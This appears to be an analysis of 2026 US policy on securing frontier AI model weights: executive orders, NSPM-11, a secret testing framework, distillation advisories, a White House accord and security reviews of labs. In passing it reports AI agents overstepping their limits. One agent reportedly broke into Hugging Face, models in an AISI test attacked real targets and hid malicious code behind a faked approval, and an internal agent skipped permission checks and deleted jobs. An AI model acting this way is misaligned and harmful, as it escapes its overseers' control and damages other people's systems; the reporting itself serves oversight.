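If Warner's account is even roughly right, a model could break into classified networks within hours, which would make two standards for protecting model weights look too low. RAND's SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence, and Congress has told the Pentagon to require protection like that of classified networks for its most capable AI systems.

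### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June, nine days before Warner spoke. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it is mostly about defending computer systems from attack. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen government networks, and the Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate on finding flaws and distributing fixes. The order also encourages giving organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks wider access to defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

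The opening statement of policy promises to protect "American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". This is the familiar commercial and competitive reason for preventing theft, and it would apply to a chip design as well as a model. No later section contains a measure against the theft of AI models.

Section 3 instructs officials to develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.

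This solves one problem with Biden's 2023 order, which used training computation as a rough stand-in for hacking ability. A test measures that ability directly. But a developer cannot run a classified test itself, so it has to ask the government whether its model qualifies, and the order lets officials decide when sharing the assessments is appropriate.

The same section calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask that question, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. The government could have access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners, subject to appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

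These requirements are the closest the order comes to weight security. Because hacking ability is the only criterion for a covered model, the order implies a link between that ability and protection. In one way this link is closer than in the 2023 order, which listed hacking as one of three examples of danger. But the protection is much narrower, because it applies to the government's access and not to everything the developer does with the weights.

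Suppose a company finishes training a covered model on 1 July, plans to give it to trusted partners on 1 October and plans to sell it from 1 December. The government could have access from 1 September. The share of the time between training and sale in which the order's protections would apply is:

30 days ÷ 153 days ≈ 0.20

For the other four-fifths, the order sets no security requirements for the company, so a thief could wait, or steal the weights in July. Unlike Biden's order, this one does not even require the company to describe its defences.

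Government access can also create a new target. The order allows officials to test the model through the developer's servers, which requires no extra copy of the weights, or to receive a copy. If they receive one, the security of the weights depends on a government network as well as the developer's.

Section 3(c) prevents officials from using the section to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing or distributing a model. It does not rule out other security rules, such as a requirement to keep weights on isolated servers. That would not be a licence, since a company could still build and release its model without asking anyone. The order does not create such a requirement.

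The order's section on crime makes it a priority to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. That would cover an outsider who used an AI agent to break into a laboratory's computers and copy its weights, but not a researcher who copied the same file onto a drive by hand, who could still face charges under existing law.

### What NSPM-11 promises AI companies

Three days later Trump signed NSPM-11, which replaced Biden's NSM-25 and mainly concerns the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Section 4(c), the most relevant passage, directs the defence and energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help protect the country's "most cutting-edge" AI. It lists "malicious distillation attacks" among the threats.

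The memorandum does not use the words "theft" or "weights". Weights clearly count as cutting-edge technology, but distillation is the only method of copying that the White House singles out. NSM-25 was clearer about weights, because its term "critical technical artifacts" always included them. The new memorandum drops that term and the instruction to consider foreign access to weights when reviewing investments.

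NSPM-11 is more specific than NSM-25 about the help agencies may give. They may share intelligence on threats, stage joint mock attacks, help vet staff, improve the physical and digital security of data centres, and provide technical support like that given to defence contractors. They may also support security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". This research support addresses part of Nevo's argument for SL5, that companies will not pay for the highest level of security themselves. Help with vetting could be equally useful, because a company has no intelligence files on its applicants.

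None of this binds a company, and the word "may" leaves the choice of help to the agencies. The memorandum does set dates, which follow from its time limits and those of the executive order:

| Task | Source | Responsible | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form the clearinghouse for software flaws | Order, section 2(d) | Treasury | 2 July |
| Develop the classified tests and the voluntary framework | Order, section 3 | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |
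| Plan computing for national security, including high-security AI facilities | NSPM-11, section 4(b) | President's science adviser and budget director, with other agencies | 3 September |
| Issue a classified annex | NSPM-11, section 3(d) | Not specified | 3 September |
| Form partnerships to secure AI technologies | NSPM-11, section 4(c) | Defence and energy departments, Director of National Intelligence, NSA | 3 October |
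| Submit baseline AI security practices for national security agencies | NSPM-11, section 5(e) | Director of National Intelligence, Defense Department, NSA | 3 October |

The security practices in the last row are meant to protect the confidentiality of the country's most critical AI systems and to prevent tampering and failure. Confidentiality would naturally include keeping weights secret. But the practices are for the national security agencies, so a laboratory would have to follow them only if a contract required it.

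The memorandum's stated aim is a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over adversaries. It does not give hacking ability as a reason to protect models, in section 4(c) or elsewhere, so it is no more explicit on this point than NSM-25. The classified annex could include this reason, but companies without clearance could not read it.

Another part of the memorandum, Section 2(c), may make weights less secure. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system on which the military depends. Contracts could achieve some of this, but the surest way would be for the government to run the model on its own machines, which requires a copy of the weights. RAND advises keeping as few copies as possible. A copy on a classified network may be safer than one in a commercial data centre, but it would still be another target for attackers, and Warner's account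 gives some reason to worry about that.

NSPM-11 also rescinds NSM-25's "associated guidance" without listing it. That guidance may include NIST's unfinished draft on misuse risk, whose appendix linked hacking ability to theft more explicitly than any presidential document had. Either way, the two presidential documents on which the draft was based, the 2023 order and NSM-25, have both been rescinded.

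### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework for covered models by the deadline but did not publish it. The order classifies the tests, and the threshold is also secret. The framework itself is not classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and many observers had expected to see it. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

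Most public information therefore comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. The framework does not cover open models, and its text reportedly rules out any interpretation that would restrict them after release.

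Three of the reported terms concern security. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, detailed logs would record who used it, and employees would have limited access. Axios does not specify whether these are the developer's employees or the government's. If they are the developer's, the framework goes further than the order, because it would restrict what a company does with its own model.

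These terms would only just pass the test of naming a measure. Access logs are part of RAND's lowest level, SL1. A "high-security environment" could mean anything from a locked server room to an isolated network with armed guards. The reports mention no class of attacker that the protection must withstand. As with the order, the terms apply only during the review.

Even the companies concerned have limited access to the framework. They had commented on a draft, but officials at the August meeting did not let them scan or photograph the final text, and a security team cannot easily follow storage rules from memory. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a follow-up in September, reported the restriction. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government in effect telling industry, "you know what I mean". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White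 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The September account also says the framework has no process for publicly reporting harm that models cause before release. This mattered because an OpenAI agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Weight theft is a different kind of incident, and nothing reported about the framework suggests that a company would have to disclose it.

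Participation is voluntary, so coverage depends on persuading companies to take part. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in late June the White House was publicly pressing Meta to join the review programme, which OpenAI, Google and others had already joined. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that the administration was also considering extending the programme to open models. Storage rules would make sense for an open model only until the day it is published.

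### The advisory on distillation

The government has published much more on distillation, the one kind of copying that NSPM-11 names. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April Kratsios accused groups based mostly in China of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models. The Washington Examiner described the same campaigns as "cracking into" American networks. That wording blurs the difference between distillation and a break-in. A distiller queries the model as a customer, though often a dishonest one, and does not need to break into anything.

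The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI alleges that DeepSeek used answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models to train its R1 and V3 models, and that its published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of obtaining this data. It also alleges that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into believing it was a MiniMax product. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

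Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's answers without changing or moving the stronger model's weights. Toner (2026) notes that this differs somewhat from the method Google researchers developed in 2015 for image and speech recognition. The modern version is largely a way to make good training data, which is scarce and expensive.

Guarding weights does not interfere with this process. Encryption, isolated storage and staff vetting all protect the file, but a developer that sells access has to let answers out. Even RAND's cap on outgoing data might not help. For a model of one terabyte, the cap suggested for SL4 is 50 gigabytes a year. A campaign that collected 10 billion tokens, at four bytes each, would need only:

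10^10 × 4 bytes = 40 gigabytes

The cap works against theft because a thief needs a large part of a huge file. A distiller needs far less data, since it supplies its own model and computing power.

The agencies therefore recommend different defences. Developers should look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately reaches its maximum usage, and share what they find with cloud companies and other developers. They should also "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful.

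That last measure could hurt honest customers. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts and 24,000 of them, the number Anthropic reported in February, belong to distillers. A detector that caught 95 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would flag 22,800 distiller accounts and nearly 100,000 honest ones. About four in five of the accounts receiving worse answers would therefore be honest. A programmer checking software for flaws might not notice that the answers had become less reliable.

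The advisory's stated concern is American technological leadership. The abilities it lists for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun include software engineering, mathematics and legal work, but not hacking. But hacking skill depends heavily on programming skill, and Kimi K3 was the most capable open model for hacking when the British and American institutes tested it. If the allegation about Fable 5 is true, distillation may have helped put some of that ability into model weights anyone can download, though how much it contributed is unknown.

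Restricting who can use a model does more against distillation than securing its weights. Mythos Preview is absent from the agencies' lists for those five companies, whereas Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the public, is on Moonshot's. This is weak evidence, since a successful campaign might have gone undetected, and the Discord group showed that the restriction could be evaded. But a distiller would find it much harder to open thousands of fraudulent accounts in a programme for about 50 vetted organisations.

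In May, Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that artists, authors and news organisations are suing American developers, the companies the agencies want to protect, for training on their work without permission. This similarity weakens the developers' commercial complaint about distillation, but it has no bearing on whether the spread of a dangerous ability would harm other people.

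### How supporters and critics read the directives

NSPM-11 orders agencies to offer laboratories help in protecting models from theft, but a laboratory's protection would not change if it declined. Several commentators describe the memorandum's direction fairly but find more protection in it than its wording provides. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* presents guarding frontier models from theft as one of the memorandum's purposes, and Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) says agencies have orders to guard models and data centres from foreign adversaries. OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge* approves of the memorandum partly because high-security computing could reduce intellectual property theft.

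Others see the memorandum as chiefly about the government's reliance on private suppliers. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the United States depends on technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". On this reading, protecting the laboratories protects the government's supply of AI, which is a good reason to guard the models it uses whether or not they can hack.

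*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil liberties group EPIC, says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI was leaving Americans exposed.

Critics of the executive order have focused on the secrecy of its framework. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only selected companies would know the details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry could not tell which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told Mitchell that the country should not have to choose between national security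 and transparency.

Semafor partly defended the framework. It granted that nobody would accept secret tests for medicines or cars, but argued that AI safety science is too young for the government to have much worth hiding. In its view, the framework's practical value is that it gives officials early notice of new abilities, including offensive ones they would want to keep private anyway.

Secrecy is easier to justify for the tests than for the security terms, because a developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. The European code publicly specifies the kind of attacker that defences must stop, and has companies send the details of those defences to a regulator in confidence. The White House could do the same without helping a thief, and developers who were not at the August meeting would then know what to prepare for.

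Commentators at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai concluded from the two June directives that the administration still preferred innovation and light regulation. The texts support this. Officials took AI hacking seriously enough to have the NSA measure it and to ask for early access to the highest-scoring models, but they left the security of those models' weights to the companies.

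## Late 2026: the White House accord and company security

The June directives left the protection of weights to the companies. On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new set of voluntary promises, with President Trump. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call AI in general "Super Intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

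### The accord's four layers of oversight

The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and distinguishes internal from external audits.

These layers could protect weights. For example, one control might require two people to approve every copy. Internal auditors would compare the approvals with the server logs, an outside auditor would repeat the check on a sample, and the board would hear about any unapproved copy.

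But a company could also apply all four layers only to how its models behave. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke at the signing about building public confidence that the technology works as intended, though a stolen model may still work as its developer intended when the thief uses it.

Whether the accord covers theft therefore depends on standards that do not exist yet. On 3 December, the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A company could therefore hire a firm that is good at testing chatbots but has nobody who can inspect a data centre.

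The 2023 White House pledge named unreleased weights as something to protect but did not allow for outside checks. The accord provides for an outside check, but its four layers do not identify weights as something to protect or specify which thieves a company should be able to stop. The layers also apply in the same way regardless of a model's hacking ability.

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The accord has no penalty, but the White House is considering giving it legal force, which could add one.

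### The Paris Call and the bills in Congress

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

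The alerts could help with weight security if the signatories treat the theft of weights as a serious incident. California's law requires a developer to report stolen weights only after someone has been hurt. An earlier alert would let other companies look for the same intruder and let possible victims prepare.

Members of Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which was law by 4 December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

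Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would not hold a developer with weak defences to any federal minimum. The new regulator might still draw attention to the problem.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator could in principle refuse approval until the developer improved its security. However, a thief can steal a model before its developer applies for approval, and companies keep some models for their own research and never release them.

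The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn who can copy the weights much more easily than an outside reviewer could. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability would not clearly cover a stolen model, because an attack that a thief orders is intentional. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

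One dispute over the annual defence bill is about export controls on AI chips. Congress was considering stricter controls on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). A thief needs advanced chips to run a stolen frontier model at scale, so stricter controls could make theft less rewarding, but not harder.

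### Reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not leading states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report.

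Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who listed steps for improving security, has studied both companies' practices and told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a serious limitation because SL3 depends partly on how many people can copy the weights and how much data can leave the protected servers. An outsider would struggle to measure either by reading published security documents, interviewing former employees and probing systems that face the internet. RAND could therefore have missed strong defences as easily as weak ones.

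The rating is more credible for Anthropic because the company's own account of its defences points the same way.

### What Anthropic leaves out of scope

Anthropic calls its current set of protections ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. The company first applied them to Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them but could not rule it out. One part of ASL-3 deals with jailbreaks and the other with protecting weights from non-state attackers.

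Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document published in August, includes an appendix on weight security. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis, the appendix divides attackers in a way that can be compared with RAND's scale:

| Attacker | RAND level | Anthropic's ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies | SL3 or lower, depending on their resources | In scope |
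| Insiders | SL3 | Sophisticated insiders are out of scope |
| Leading state hackers | SL4 or SL5 | Out of scope if they combine several new zero-days |

Anthropic leaves out sophisticated insiders, so the security it describes is close to SL3 but not clearly equal to it, which is roughly what the reviews found. The size of the gap depends on what counts as sophisticated. The exclusion of states is also narrower than it sounds, because a state that relied on a stolen password might still face defences built for criminals.

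Anthropic says that no frontier developer can stop the excluded attackers, and that it is investing heavily to become able to do so. The comparison with competitors matters to a customer choosing a supplier, but learning that every company is exposed does little to reassure a government worried about theft by China.

The appendix lists ten controls. Four of them make stolen login details less useful: physical security keys, approval of individual devices, hourly login checks for powerful cloud accounts, and rules that reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations. Anthropic's computers run only approved programs, which blocks much ordinary malware. The company also divides its network into separate parts, restricts where cloud storage can be located, requires two people to approve access to weights, limits outgoing data, and monitors its systems for unusual activity.

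This list is much more concrete than those in most government documents. But Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls, and the public version does not show which six, so a reader cannot tell whether the two-person rule, for example, has exceptions. An outside reviewer could check in confidence. The trust that helps govern Anthropic had the power to request an external review but had not used it when the document came out, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

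Anthropic expects protection to become harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computing sites, and their suppliers vary in security. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than it is improving defences. And as the company makes it harder for customers to misuse or distil its models, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. A developer that succeeds against distillation may therefore need to spend more on preventing break-ins.

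### Hacking in the company's own risk assessment

The August document is organised around four threats: misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), automated AI research, and two categories of chemical and biological weapons. Hacking is not one of them, although Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Mowshowitz called the omission odd.

In a February 2026 document, Anthropic listed weight security among its measures against chemical and biological weapons. The August document's table of contents also lists it among the barriers to misaligned models. The security blogger nevertheless considers hacking the largest influence on the August document, including its appendix about weights. A formal assessment of hacking would make it easier to judge how much protection a model like Mythos needs.

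The document also describes what such a model can do without safeguards. In July, the British institute AISI ran one challenge 122 times on several models that had internet access. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix and using a second account to fake another person's approval.

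Anthropic sells a public model, Claude Fable 5, that has the same weights as Mythos 5. The main difference is that Fable 5 has a broader set of classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights without the classifiers would therefore have Mythos 5. Vetting Mythos customers does not prevent such a theft, and serving Fable 5 to the public requires more running copies of the weights than a small restricted programme would.

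### Recent break-ins and blind spots

The August document gives new details about the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April. Contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. The key gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had accessed weights or customer data.

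The 90-minute response was fast, but it came after a two-week delay in detection. An equally long delay during a theft of weights would leave a company dependent on its cap on outgoing data. In two weeks, a thief could take a tenth of a one-terabyte model, which RAND assumes may be enough, at a rate of:

10^11 bytes ÷ (14 days × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 83 kilobytes per second

A cap would have to be below that rate to defeat an intruder who stayed hidden that long, so a safe cap depends on how quickly the company notices intruders.

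Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents also had gaps. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the damage. An agent quietly copying a file would not have alerted the company in this way. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely stop agents from skipping the checks.

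In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* described how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. The episode supports the concern that AI lets a small team do work that once required a larger one. However, entering a company's network does not by itself give access to its model weights, which should sit behind further defences.

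AI companies are hiring people who know how foreign intelligence services operate. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Such recruits can help a company recognise spies, but they cannot replace a physical limit on outgoing data.

### The cryptography findings

The case for stopping state hackers became much stronger in early December. On 2 December, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Three days later, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) said that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

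The companies told the US government about the discoveries first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public. Mehta described the discoveries as software able to break certain encryption standards, which goes further than the companies' statement. According to Bloomingbit (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

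Keeping the methods secret is less effective if someone can steal the model that found them. The thief would know from the announcements that a weakness exists, and could run the model again and again until it found one. Suppose each long attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success. After 60 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

The real chance could be far lower, especially if human experts guided the original work. The thief would also need enough chips for all those attempts.

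States would gain the most from repeating the discovery, and they are also the attackers that Anthropic's protections are least able to stop. The Israeli news site ynet, in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), describes the practice of "harvest now, decrypt later", in which a state stores encrypted messages until it can read them. A criminal gang is much less likely to have years of intercepted diplomatic traffic.

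A company can fix an ordinary software flaw by installing an update, but new encryption does not protect messages that a spy copied before the change. Preventing theft still helps, because some secrets lose their value with time and each organisation that switches to the new encryption stops adding to the spy's collection.

The NSA and the companies urge a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the new US post-quantum standards. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined them in a similar appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027.

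Faisal writes that an adversary could obtain the discoveries "through theft or its own research". He does not attribute the point about theft to the NSA or the companies, whose advice concerns the people who use encryption. The argument that the findings make weights more important to guard is reasonable, but it comes from press coverage and from reasoning about the facts, not from the official warnings.

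The argument has two limits. First, both companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a rival with a similarly strong model could do so without stealing anything. Second, a thief could steal a written account of the method instead of the weights, and that account, like the algorithmic insights RAND studied, could be short enough to fit under a cap on outgoing data. Besides the model, each company therefore has to protect its notes on the method and the people who know it.

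Unreleased models are at least easier to protect, because the isolated network in the draft SL5 standard suits a model that serves no customers.

### Who should pay, and who should enforce?

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between the risks that AI companies describe and what they spend on security. She said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen also wants the companies to act more urgently, but wants the government to give them classified threat assessments and specialist help.

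The two positions are compatible. A legal duty would address the incentive problem that Nevo described, and classified assessments would help companies decide which defences to build.

A duty would also address the loss of speed, because a rule that slowed all American developers equally would not change their relative positions. It would not slow Chinese developers, so officials who mainly care about the national lead would still have a reason to keep the rule light. Officials who fear theft by China have a reason to make it strict, because a lead is worth less if a rival can copy it.

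Delaying security work could make it cost more. In 2025, TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described an outside study that found the leading data centres open to both model theft and cheap sabotage. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the study, warned that dozens of sites might become "stranded assets" because nobody could retrofit them to the necessary level of security. If he is right, builders need a security standard before construction starts, and somebody has to decide who pays for features that customers will not notice.

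Anthropic (2026) asked for federal rules in a June proposal, which said that transparency alone was not enough for advanced AI and that developers should publish test results, safety frameworks and a risk report at least every six months. The company also wanted states to keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong law. Regular public reports would help outsiders notice when a company narrows the list of attackers it tries to stop, though outsiders still could not use them to inspect the redacted controls.

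Under the White House accord, companies will choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor with real access could settle part of the dispute over SL3 by counting the people who can copy weights and testing the limits on outgoing data. But an auditor hired by the company has a reason to avoid results that embarrass it. Government evaluators like those proposed in the SAFE AI Act would not depend on the company for fees, but the government would have to compete for security specialists with AI companies, which can pay them more.
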